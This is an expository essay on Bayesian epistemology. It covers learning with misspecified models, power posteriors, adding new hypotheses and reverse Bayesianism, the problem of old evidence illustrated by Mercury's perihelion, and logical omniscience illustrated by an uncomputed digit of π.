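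The analysis is more complicated when the reasoner's choices affect what she sees. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a monopolist who believes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, when the true relationship is curved. The line that fits best depends on the prices the monopolist has charged, which depend on the line the monopolist believes in. Berk's theorem doesn't apply directly because the distribution of the data keeps changing. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result and shows that credence concentrates on models that are nearly the closest available to the truth, given the mix of actions taken so far.

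### When the best wrong hypothesis loses

A Bayesian with a wrong model may not end up with the best hypothesis on her list. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found simple cases of this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. They fitted polynomial curves of degree up to 50, wrongly assuming that the noise was equally large everywhere.

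The flat line y = 0 predicts best, and the prior gave substantial weight to the simplest model, which contains that line. But after 100 data points, standard Bayesian inference fitted a curve that followed the noise and predicted new points badly. In the main experiments, which used independent input variables instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as data accumulated.

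The points at zero caused the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the right line. Without them, standard Bayesian inference did very well. Roughly, predictions that fit the data must be confident at zero and uncertain elsewhere, and no single model on the list can provide both. An average over many bending curves can, because the curves can agree near zero and disagree elsewhere. The average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, although it predicts the value of y less accurately.

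This is consistent with Berk's theorem, which holds only under certain conditions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that show the need for extra assumptions. Even when the posterior does reach the best hypothesis, it can need far more data than it would with a correct model, as Grünwald and van Ommen found when they used a single model with many parameters.

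### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their repair is to give the data less weight:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η,

where η is usually between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary conditionalization, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. With η at 0.5, two observations count as much as one did before. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, learns η by testing how well the earlier data predict the later data. It chose about 0.4 for the polynomial example and predicted well. In their experiments it did hardly any worse than standard Bayesian inference when the model was correct.

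An exponent can also correct overconfidence about a parameter. Suppose a clinic models its daily number of calls with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, but the true mean is 4 and the true variance is 16. After 100 days, the clinic's 95% interval for the mean extends about 0.4 on either side of its estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true mean only about 67% of the time. An exponent of 1/4 doubles the width of the intervals, so that they contain the true mean about 95% of the time. Jewson notes that when a model has several parameters, no single exponent will generally correct all of them.

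The exponent has less effect on predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, the choice of exponent makes almost no difference to predictions. In the coin example, an exponent of 0.5 makes the odds on 0.4 after 100 tosses 28 to 1 instead of 794 to 1, but the reasoner still approaches certainty, because the exponent doesn't add the hypothesis she left out.

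It is also unclear how to choose η. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. In their model of how a word's meanings change over time, an η of 0.6 worked better than 1, and the fit collapsed at 0.3. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise, the check can't distinguish one value of η from another.

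Other repairs in Jewson's review replace the logarithm of the likelihood with a different measure of fit, often one that a few extreme observations can't dominate. When every hypothesis on the list is false, different measures can favour different hypotheses. This seems unavoidable, since the best one depends on what the reasoner wants to use it for.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

A better remedy, when available, is to think of the true hypothesis, but conditionalization has no step for this. It can't raise a credence from zero, and a possibility the reasoner never thought of has no credence to raise. David Lewis remarked that the ideal subject of his argument, unlike us, has no conceptual discoveries left to make.

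*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. It then occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every result would be positive. The table uses equal priors, both before and after she thinks of this.

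| Hypothesis | Likelihood of five positives | Credence with two hypotheses | Credence with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions taken | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |
| Precautions not taken | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Strips contaminated | 1 | none | 0.9997 |

The last column looks right, but she can't get to it from the one before by conditionalizing.

A reasoner can prepare for such discoveries by reserving some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose the inspector had reserved 10% and divided the rest equally between her two explicit hypotheses. To conditionalize on the five positives, she would need their probability given that neither explicit hypothesis was true. If she chose 1/32, the probability of five heads in five tosses of a fair coin, her credence in the catch-all would rise to 96%. If she chose 1/100,000, it would fall to 0.7%.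 The right figure is an average over theories nobody has thought of, so she has no good way to choose.

Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical prior. On the approach that he and Wesley Salmon sketched, a reasoner has only relative credences, conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn add the rule that enlarging the list should not change the ratios between the credences in the old hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with two old theories whose credences are in the ratio 1:2. If a new theory enters with weight 3, the ratio becomes 1:2:3, and the credence in the first theory falls from 1/3 to 1/6. It falls because it is now conditional on a larger set of hypotheses, not because of evidence against the theory.

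John Earman objected that people need unconditional credences to make decisions. An inspector deciding whether to close a restaurant wants to know how likely it is to poison someone, not just how likely that is if her list of hypotheses is complete. Leonard Savage and John Harsanyi held that people often have to decide using simplifying assumptions anyway. That is true, but some assumptions are safer than others. Before the inspector thought of the strips, her relative credences would have supported closing the restaurant at once. The best warning that her list was incomplete was that both hypotheses made five positives very unlikely. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that such surprises can prompt a search for new theories, but their model doesn't cover the decision to search.

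### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached much the same rule by studying choices. In Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a state of the world specifies what consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence increases the number to nine. Karni and Vierø assume, among other things, that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. From axioms of this kind they derive that the old states keep their relative probabilities when new ones appear:

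P_new(H | the old possibilities) = P_old(H).

This reverses conditionalization, because conditioning the new credences on the old possibilities recovers the old credences. In the example with three theories, (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, which is the old credence.

The rule is plausible when a discovery only adds a rival hypothesis, but some discoveries also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose all five of the inspector's tests had been negative. With equal priors, her credence that the kitchen takes precautions would have been 74%. She then realizes that someone may have tipped off the owner, who would then have taken precautions that day whatever the kitchen's usual practice. If she thinks a tip-off had a 50% chance at either kind of kitchen, her credence should fall to about 60%. This lowers the odds from 2.9 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so keeping the old ratio would be a mistake.

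A defender can say that the old hypotheses were really "precautions and no tip-off" and "no precautions and no tip-off", and that the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. This works, but the inspector could not have described her hypotheses that way before she thought of a tip-off, so she has to decide how to restate them in her new terms before she can apply the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the rule in another respect, by allowing a discovery to rule out some states that had seemed possible.

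### What fixes the newcomer's share?

These rules don't determine the new theory's weight, which was 3 in the example. A weight of 0.03 would hardly have affected the first theory's credence, and a weight of 97 would have reduced it to 1%. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that the reasoner may use base rates or other objective information to set the weight, and otherwise has to rely on considerations outside their framework.

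Giving the catch-all hypothesis a definite prior limits the total probability that new theories can receive. But Earman worried that later theories would then get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.0002. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's prior unspecified, but then it no longer limits any theory's share. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe, and whose choices reveal how likely they think this is. Such choices, along with a record of how often past lists of theories proved incomplete, could help set the catch-all's prior, but they don't determine how much of it a particular theory should get.

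Giving a new hypothesis too large a share of the probability can do lasting harm. Suppose that after 20 tosses of a fair coin, someone proposes a theory on which exactly those 20 results were inevitable. The results have probability 1 on this theory and about one in a million if the coin is fair, so if both hypotheses get the same prior, the new theory will look about a million times more probable. Later tosses will probably refute it soon, but someone can always propose another that fits the results so far. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, because such theories can be proposed endlessly.

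The paper's remedy is to give new theories no credit for data already collected, by assigning those data the same probability under the new theory as the reasoner had given them. That restores a version of the guarantee, but the inspector's five positives could then no longer support the hypothesis that her strips were contaminated. She would have to test more dishes before that hypothesis could become more probable relative to the others. This seems too strict in her case, because contaminated strips are a familiar problem she could have thought of before the meal, whereas nobody could have proposed the theory about the coin without seeing the tosses.

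The inspector also doesn't need a precise prior. Five positives are 3,125 times as likely under contamination as in a kitchen without precautions, so contamination is the more probable explanation unless her prior for it would have been below about 1 in 6,000.

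## Can evidence already known support a new theory?

The food inspector already had all five positive tests when she thought of contaminated strips, but the tests still supported that explanation. Scientists also use evidence they already have to support new theories. The standard example is the shift in Mercury's perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, which moves a little with each orbit. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognized that it shifts faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, even allowing for the pull of the other planets. By 1915 astronomers put the excess at about an eightieth of a degree per century (45 seconds of arc, give or take 5).

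Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused the excess, and von Seeliger suggested a ring of matter around the Sun. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity gives 43 seconds without either addition. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, notes that Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit in constructing the theory, and that physicists then and now have regarded the orbit as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

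In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble agreeing with the physicists. Let H be general relativity and E the excess shift. Anyone who has conditionalized on E has credence 1 in it, so she gives no credence to H being true and E false. P(H and E) therefore equals P(H), and

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Bayesians usually say that E supports H for a person if her credence in H given E is higher than her credence in H. The problem of old evidence is that, by this standard, E could not support general relativity for Einstein, who already knew E, and cannot support any theory for anyone else who already knows it.

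Pointing out that nobody is completely certain of a measurement doesn't help much with the problem. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, finds it remarkable that even Richard Jeffrey, who denied that we need to be certain of any matter of fact, did not dismiss the problem this way. Suppose a physicist's credence in E is 0.999, her credence in H is 0.1, and H entails E. Then her credence in H given E is 0.1 / 0.999, or about 0.1001. E supports H, but far too weakly to explain why Mercury's orbit impressed physicists.

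### What an ur-prior can answer

Glymour's problem contains two questions. The static question is whether E supports H for a physicist today, who has known both for years. The dynamic question is why Einstein's confidence in H rightly rose in 1915, even though he had long known E.

We can answer the static question with an ur-prior, which encodes how someone would assess any total body of evidence. It can give E a probability below 1 even though everyone is now certain of E. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells reports a test of this kind that Brian Skyrms suggested to him. The test starts from an initial prior and compares the probability of H given all the evidence with its probability given all the evidence except E. If the first is higher, E is part of the evidence for H.

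The test gives the same answer whatever order the evidence came in, which is an advantage over asking whether E raised someone's credence when she learned it. In Eells's example, a theory has probability 0.5 at first, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. Learning E raises someone's credence from 0.5 to 0.7 if she learns it before F, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 if she learns it after. Once she knows both, E counts against the theory on Skyrms's test in either case, because removing E would raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.9. The test needs some care with duplicates. If two almanacs report the same measurement, removing either report alone changes nothing, so neither would count as evidence unless we remove both.

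An ur-prior doesn't answer the dynamic question. It obeys the axioms of probability, so it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the truth that general relativity (with suitable assumptions about the Sun and Mercury) entails the excess shift. A person who followed it would have given the theory full credit for Mercury as soon as she thought of the theory, and Einstein's calculation would have told her nothing new. LessWrong's *Problem of Old Evidence* describes the usual Bayesian analysis as pretending that all hypotheses were around from the very beginning.

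### Garber's new proposition

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience*, answers that Einstein did learn something new in 1915. He had known E for years, but he had not known X, the proposition that H entails E. If Einstein was unsure of X before the calculation, he could conditionalize on it afterwards.

Suppose he was certain of E throughout, and his credence in H was 0.1. His credence that H entails E was 0.8 given H, and 0.3 given that H is false.

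| Possibility | Before the calculation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| H is true and entails E | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| H is true and does not entail E | 0.02 | 0 |
| H is false and entails E | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| H is false and does not entail E | 0.63 | 0 |

His credence in H rises to 0.08 / 0.35, or about 0.23. If he had found that H does not entail E, it would have fallen to about 0.03.

The rise comes entirely from the gap between 0.8 and 0.3, so we need a reason to think a true theory is more likely than a false one to entail E. Garber doesn't give a general reason. He proves that infinitely many probability functions give E probability 1 and still let X raise the probability of H, which shows only that such a rise is possible. In a note he says he could not find any illuminating set of circumstances in which it is always reasonable to expect the gap. If H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and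 E is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, there is no reason to expect it.

Jeffrey offered a reason that fits Mercury well, which is that if E is true, only a false theory can entail that E is false. Suppose Einstein thought that H had an 80% chance of making a definite prediction about Mercury, whether or not H was true. If H was true, any such prediction had to be right, so the chance of a correct prediction was 0.8. If H was false, the prediction might be wrong, and a three in eight chance of its being right would reduce the chance of a correct prediction to 0.3. Precision matters for the same reason, because a false theory is less likely to land close enough to a precisely measured figure. If it had only a one in forty chance of doing so, 0.3 would become 0.02, and Einstein's credence in H would rise from 0.1 to 0.82.

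Jeffrey's proof assumes that learning that H makes a definite prediction about E, right or wrong, would not lower one's credence in H. Sprenger, in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, objects that this confuses two virtues of a theory, because making definite predictions gives scientists good reason to work on it but does not make it more plausible. Karl Popper thought that such theories were less probable because they rule out more.

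Eells shows that the assumption is also quite restrictive. Suppose someone thinks H is equally likely to entail E and to entail its opposite. Since E is known to be true, H is false if it entails the opposite. So once she learns that H entails one or the other, her credence in H can be at most 1/2. If it was already 0.6, the assumption fails. But she might still gain confidence in H on learning that it entails E, so Jeffrey's assumption is sufficient but not necessary. Eells concludes that no single condition will cover every case, and that we should look at the background beliefs in particular historical cases. This seems right. Jeffrey himself gave the example of a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct gravitational red shift. A sensible person would suspect that the theory contradicts itself and therefore implies everything.

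### Can a coherent reasoner be unsure of an entailment?

The numbers in Garber's table add up to 1, and they break no axiom if X is a sentence with no internal structure, which is how Garber treats it. He adds only the requirement that anyone certain of both H and X must be certain of E.

Van Fraassen thinks this requirement is too weak to make X mean "H entails E", since "H and E are both true" and many other sentences also meet it. The obvious addition is a version of conditional proof, which says that if E holds on the supposition of H, whatever else one might come to learn, then H entails E. But a person who is certain of E will stay certain of it whatever she conditionalizes on, including H. She would then have to be certain that H entails E, and that every other theory does too, including the theory of acupuncture. X would be old evidence as well. To avoid this she would have to consider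 credences she might have had without E, and it is hard to say what those are.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define entailment in terms of a person's credences. It is less of a problem in Einstein's case, because he understood what it meant to derive one equation from another and could reasonably wonder whether a particular derivation would work.

Eells objects to how Garber chooses which logical truths a reasoner must be certain of. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") in her working language, even one that takes a thousand pages to write down. But she may doubt that everything red is red, a simple truth whose proof depends on the word "everything", which propositional logic does not analyse. Requiring certainty about the truths of a stronger logic would raise the same problem. Eells would prefer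 the requirement to depend on how complex a logical truth is, but he offers no measure of complexity.

So Garber's reasoner is coherent only in a limited sense. If she prices X at 0.35, a bookie who has done the calculation can pay her $0.35 for a ticket that is bound to pay $1. Van Fraassen points out that losing such a bet doesn't show that she is irrational if she could not have known that X was necessarily true.

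### The physics student

John Earman raised a different difficulty. A physics student might learn that general relativity entails Mercury's excess shift before she has formed any credence in the theory, perhaps because her lecturer introduced it that way. Learning this doesn't raise her credence in the theory, because she had no earlier credence to raise. Yet Mercury's orbit seems to support the theory for her as much as for Einstein.

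Garber allows for cases like this in a note. He says that someone's first credence in a hypothesis she has just begun to consider can reflect what she already knows about its relation to past evidence. That seems sensible, but it means conditionalization plays no part in explaining the student's credence. She has to weigh the new theory in some other way, as the inspector did with contamination. The ur-prior does better here because it lets us compare the probability of H with and without E, regardless of when the student heard of either.

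### Explaining instead of entailing

Many good explanations do not entail what they explain, so Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) let X mean that H adequately explains E, and Y mean that H's best competitor does. They assume that H is more credible in each case where it explains E than in either case where it does not, except that H may be equally credible when both theories explain E and when neither does. Learning X then raises the credence in H, because the credence given X is an average of the higher values and the credence given not-X is an average of the lower ones. The assumptions are plausible, but they come close to stating the conclusion, which is also Sprenger's complaint about one of Earman's conditions.

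Eva and Hartmann (2019) point out in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that these assumptions permit some odd credences. The following example satisfies all of the assumptions.

| Which theory explains E? | Probability | Credence in H if so |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Only H | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only the competitor | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This person starts with a credence of 0.69 in H. Learning that H explains E raises it to 0.825, as the theorem requires. If she then learns that the competitor fails to explain E, her credence in H drops to 0.3. That is absurd, because a competitor's failure should not count against H. Eva and Hartmann show that the problem disappears if H is exactly as credible when both theories explain E as when neither does.

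They prefer a simpler account. Let A be the proposition that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. They assume only that H is more likely if A is true than if A is false. The account uses Jeffrey's rule because scientists need not become certain of A. Suppose a physicist's credence in general relativity is 0.5 given A and 0.1 given not-A. If Einstein's calculation raises her credence in A from 0.1 to 0.8, her credence in the theory rises from 0.14 to 0.42.

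This account explains why competing explanations matter. If Vulcan had been a serious possibility in 1915, Mercury's orbit would have supported Einstein's theory much less. Eva and Hartmann also imagine a proof that a large class of incompatible theories all explain E, which would give little support to any one of them. But Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why the calculation should have raised the physicist's credence in A from 0.1 to 0.8, which is a large part of what we wanted to know. Eva and Hartmann also acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether scientists have definite credences in propositions like A.

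Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, doubts that moving from entailment to explanation helps. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer but not whether she smokes. They then discover that smoking explains lung cancer, in the sense of making it much more probable. Kinney says that any reason to become more confident that she smokes comes from the data on how often smokers and non-smokers get cancer. The explanatory claim adds nothing if the doctors already had those data, and if the data are new, there is no problem of old evidence.

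He also considers a case without such data. Two chemicals are stored in the same warehouse for the first and only time, and the warehouse burns down. Later, chemists propose a theory on which storing them together probably causes a fire. Kinney argues that even here we can't conclude that the explanation provides support by itself, because without similar fires to go on, nothing justifies Hartmann and Fitelson's assumptions. If chemists can connect the fire to more general facts about combustion, they have frequency data again. His objection is good against statistical explanations, but it doesn't apply to the Mercury case, because general relativity entails the shift and Kinney grants Garber's answer for the sake of argument.

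### Setting the evidence aside

Colin Howson used to defend another approach, on which E supports H if learning E would raise the person's credence in H, supposing she did not already know E. This is easy to assess for a die, because after seeing a sequence of rolls we can still calculate how probable that sequence was if the die was fair.

It is much harder to work out what someone's credences would have been without E in the case of Mercury. Eells notes that some theories would never have been proposed without E, and that in some cases knowing E may have saved the person's life, so without it she would be dead and have no credences. Van Fraassen asks how nineteenth-century astronomers could have missed the shift in Mercury's perihelion unless science had developed very differently, in which case we can hardly guess what they would have thought of Einstein's theory. Pregel (2023), in *Reply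 to Sprenger’s “A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence”*, adds that E is tied up with other beliefs. Anyone certain of E is also certain of "E or Q", for any Q, and may have learned a great deal from experiments that scientists ran only because they had observed E. There is no obvious rule for how much of this to remove along with E. *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025) raises similar doubts about whether anyone can determine these credences.

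Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, holds that people have separate belief states for separate tasks, which lets him avoid asking what would have happened in a different history. On this view, Einstein was certain of Mercury's orbit when he taught astronomy, but when he evaluated his theory he used a belief state whose background knowledge left the orbit out. In that state his credence in E was below 1, so E could raise his credence in H in the usual way. To stop people from choosing whatever background suits them, Fleisher considers requiring each person to use the same ur-prior for every task.

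This is a realistic picture of how scientists assess theories, but someone still has to decide what to leave out of the background. If the background includes the papers that discuss Mercury's strange orbit, E will be almost certain again. Fleisher also differs from Garber in taking the dynamic question to be about a person who has just formulated a theory and wants to evaluate it against known facts. Each belief state in his account obeys the axioms, which rules out uncertainty about whether H entails E. His account therefore fits Einstein after the calculation better than during it.

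### Howson against Garber

Howson later gave up his approach. He argues that if credences measure what a person actually believes, she cannot consistently be certain of E and give it a credence below 1. He now thinks the relevant probabilities are relations between propositions rather than anyone's credences, so we can ask how probable E is given a theory and some background information that does not include E.

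This view easily explains how Mercury's orbit supports general relativity. General relativity predicts an excess of 43 seconds, and the older theory predicts none. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the observed 45 is more than 10¹⁷ times as likely on general relativity as on the older theory. Howson argues that almost any non-negligible prior for general relativity then leads to a very high posterior.

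The calculation treats the older theory as the only alternative to general relativity. Suppose that, if general relativity is false, there is a 1% chance that unseen matter, such as the hypothesised planet Vulcan, is pulling on Mercury, and that such matter would have a 10% chance of producing the observed shift. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 1,000. That is still strong support, enough to raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.99, but it depends on judgements about unseen matter that do not follow from either theory.

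Someone can also get a large ratio by building the evidence into the theory. Eells thinks that evidence gives no support to a theory designed to explain it, though the theory may gain support from being simple or resembling other successful ones. This is too strict, since the inspector thought of contaminated strips to explain her results, and the results still support that theory. The LessWrong page reports a better answer from Marcus Hutter, which uses a prior that favours short theories, as Solomonoff's does. *Problem of Old Evidence* argues that Einstein's equations are too short to have information about Mercury hidden in them. A theory that listed the planet's movements would need a longer description, so its prior would be lower.

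Howson has several objections to Garber's account. If X is a claim about what follows from what in formal logic, it is a statement of arithmetic, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. He also objects that the account makes Einstein and other physicists wrong to say that Mercury's orbit confirmed the theory. Howson agrees that discovering X raised their confidence, but argues that a drug could also have raised it without being evidence for anything.

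These complaints are strongest on the static question, because it would be strange to tell today's physicist that Mercury's orbit is not evidence for general relativity. But Einstein's calculation, unlike a drug, gave him a good reason to change his mind. Howson concedes that on his theory no mathematical discovery can confirm anything. His theory therefore implies that the probability of general relativity given the evidence was the same before and after the calculation, and it provides no guidance for a physicist who hasn't finished the calculation.

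### Sprenger's combination

Sprenger combines Garber's new proposition, X, with credences that do not include E. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories well but does not know E and has not worked out whether H entails it. Sprenger assumes that E is certain given H and X, and that if H is false, whether it would have entailed E has no bearing on E. He also needs E to be sufficiently far from certain when H is true but does not entail it. How far depends on whether X is more likely if H is true. If X is equally likely whether or not H is true, E can have any probability below 1 in that case.

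This gives Garber's two likelihoods some of the support they lacked. Suppose the scientist starts with a credence of 0.03 in H and 0.3 in X, and treats H and X as independent. She gives E a probability of 0.1 unless H is true and entails E.

| What she has learned | Credence in H | Credence in X if H is true | Credence in X if H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
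| E and X | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |

Once she learns E, she has nearly the credences that Garber's answer required. Her credence in X given H rises, because H's entailing E would be a good explanation of why E happened. If H is false, X explains nothing, so her credence in X given that H is false stays at 0.3.

Eva and Hartmann object that the condition on E can fail. For example, someone may be confident that it is sunny and also know that she is sitting at her desk, which has no bearing on the weather. They also find Sprenger's scientist too vague, since experts who understand the same theories and data still disagree, as cosmologists do about dark matter. But people disagree about most priors, so this objection counts no more against Sprenger than against other subjective Bayesians.

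Pregel objects that Sprenger has solved the wrong problem, because Einstein was already certain of E when he made his discovery. X has to raise the probability of H in Einstein's actual credences, not in those of an imaginary scientist. Pregel considers the reply that Einstein's credences were simply the imaginary scientist's after learning E. He answers that the old problem then returns, because P(H | X) would equal P(H). But he derived that equation for an ideal reasoner who is already certain of X, and Sprenger's scientist is not. In the table, her credence in H rises from 0.10 to 0.24 when she learns X, with E already certain. So the reply succeeds for anyone whose credences have this history, or who reasons as if they did. Sprenger's scientist needs something like an ur-prior, but one that can leave uncertain what follows from a theory.

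## Must a rational reasoner know every logical truth?

Sprenger's scientist began with a credence of 0.3 that general relativity entails the shift in Mercury's orbit. But whether one statement entails another is a question of logic, and the axioms of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every contradiction. This requirement, called logical omniscience, rules out a credence of 0.3 in the entailment.

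The derivation takes only a few lines. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the axioms give probability 1 to whatever holds in every possibility. Now suppose that A entails B. Then B is true in every possibility in which A is true, and perhaps in some others, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

A coherent reasoner is therefore never less confident of a conclusion than of the premises that entail it. If two statements entail each other, she gives them the same credence. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, asks whether it was irrational to have different credences in the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma before anyone had proved these principles of set theory equivalent. It is hard to believe that having different credences was irrational then.

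Older discussions often use the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of an unsettled question. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's language model Claude. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, cautioned that day that "a claimed proof is not yet an accepted proof". The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. So the hypothesis had followed from the axioms of mathematics all along, and a coherent reasoner who was certain of those axioms would have been certain of it in 1859. By that standard, Yates and everyone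 else who doubted it over the next 167 years were incoherent.

### An uncomputed digit of π

The 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is far beyond any that people have computed, so a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible values looks sensible. But the digit follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, so anyone certain of those must give one value credence 1 and the other nine credence 0.

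Suppose the digit is 7. A bookie can pay her $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is 7. She will lose $0.90 in every logical possibility, as in a Dutch book, but the bookie must have computed the digit to know which of the ten tickets to buy. By contrast, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. A bookie who knows nothing about the proposition can sell her a ticket on each that pays $100 if it wins, collecting $105 and paying out $100. She could have found this mistake by adding her two credences. The person betting on the digit has made no mistake that she could find, and losing to a better-informed bookie doesn't show that she is irrational, since anyone would lose to a bookie who had already seen how a coin landed.

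One could reply that the coin might have landed the other way, whereas the digit had to be 7. By the test in Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, a loss is guaranteed only if it occurs under every interpretation of the non-logical words. The ticket on 7 alone fails this test, because "π" might mean some other number. But if she is also certain of the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, the bookie can sell her, for $1, a ticket that pays $1 if all of these are true, and buy the ticket on 7 as before. Under any interpretation that makes the rules and the definition true, the digit is 7 and she loses $0.90. Under any other, her $1 ticket is worthless, so she loses at least that much.

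So she fails Mahtani's test too. But the bookie still needs to know that the rules lead to 7, which takes an enormous calculation. Mahtani assumes he doesn't know what the non-logical words mean, but sets no limit on how much he can compute. MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) considers models in which the traders looking for a sure profit also have limited computing resources. This seems a fairer test of a reasoner who has the same limits.

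Accuracy arguments have the same problem. She assigns 0.1 to each digit, so her Brier score summed over the ten is 0.9. Certainty that the digit is 7 would score 0, so it is more accurate in every logical possibility. But certainty about any other digit would score 2. If she picked a digit and became certain of it, she would expect a score of 1.8, twice as bad as her current score.

### Omniscience as an ideal

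David Christensen and Declan Smithies accept logical omniscience as a standard for evaluating credences, but they don't advise anyone to try to meet it. Christensen compares it to perfect chess. Even Garry Kasparov fell short of perfect play, as every human does, but that didn't make him a bad player. Similarly, the person who assigns 0.1 to each digit may be doing as well as anyone could and still fall short of ideal rationality.

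A reasoner who doesn't know every logical truth also doesn't know every fact about the world, but nobody considers ignorance of some facts irrational. Christensen explains the difference with an example that Dogramaci reports. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one. Cherry is confident only of the general claim about cubs. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that eliminating every mistake like Kelly's would produce logical omniscience. Many people agree that a rational person must at least draw any conclusion that is one simple step away. Since a chain of simple steps leads to every consequence in standard first-order logic, this requirement seems to imply that a rational person must be logically omniscient.

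Dogramaci answers with Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind with trivial consequences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese." On this view, a person has to believe a consequence of what she knows only if it is simple or she recognizes it, and only if she is interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether a bear is about to attack her. Nobody needs to be interested in most of the steps of a long calculation, so the requirement to believe simple consequences does not extend step by step to the result. The comparison with chess fails for a similar reason, because a player has to move on every turn, while a believer can often have no opinion.

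This deals with Christensen's examples, but someone setting a price for tickets on the digit does have to make a move. Dogramaci's better point is that a person who never reasons badly could still have a limited memory and think slowly. "Calculate faster!" is a norm for calculators, and a person who fails to follow it is not being irrational, any more than someone who doesn't count the jellybeans in every jar.

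The ideal also has trouble with lucky guesses. Suppose someone becomes certain that the digit is 7 because 7 is her lucky number. She then has the credence that omniscience requires, unlike the person whose credence is 0.1. Smithies can reply that having justification for a belief differs from holding the belief because of that justification. On his account, the logical facts give everyone justification for believing that the digit is 7, but the guesser believes it for a bad reason. This reply is fair, but it introduces another standard, by which the person with credence 0.1 does better than the guesser. A theory of that standard would be more useful to a reasoner who can't compute the digit.

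### Possibilities she has not ruled out

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the probability axioms should apply to what a person has worked out. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this into a full theory. A possibility is personally possible for someone if she has not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or other means. A Dutch book shows that she is irrational only if it loses her money in every personally possible case. Accuracy dominance shows it only if some other set of credences is more accurate in every such case. Nobody has ruled out any value of the distant digit, so a credence of 0.1 in each value is permissible.

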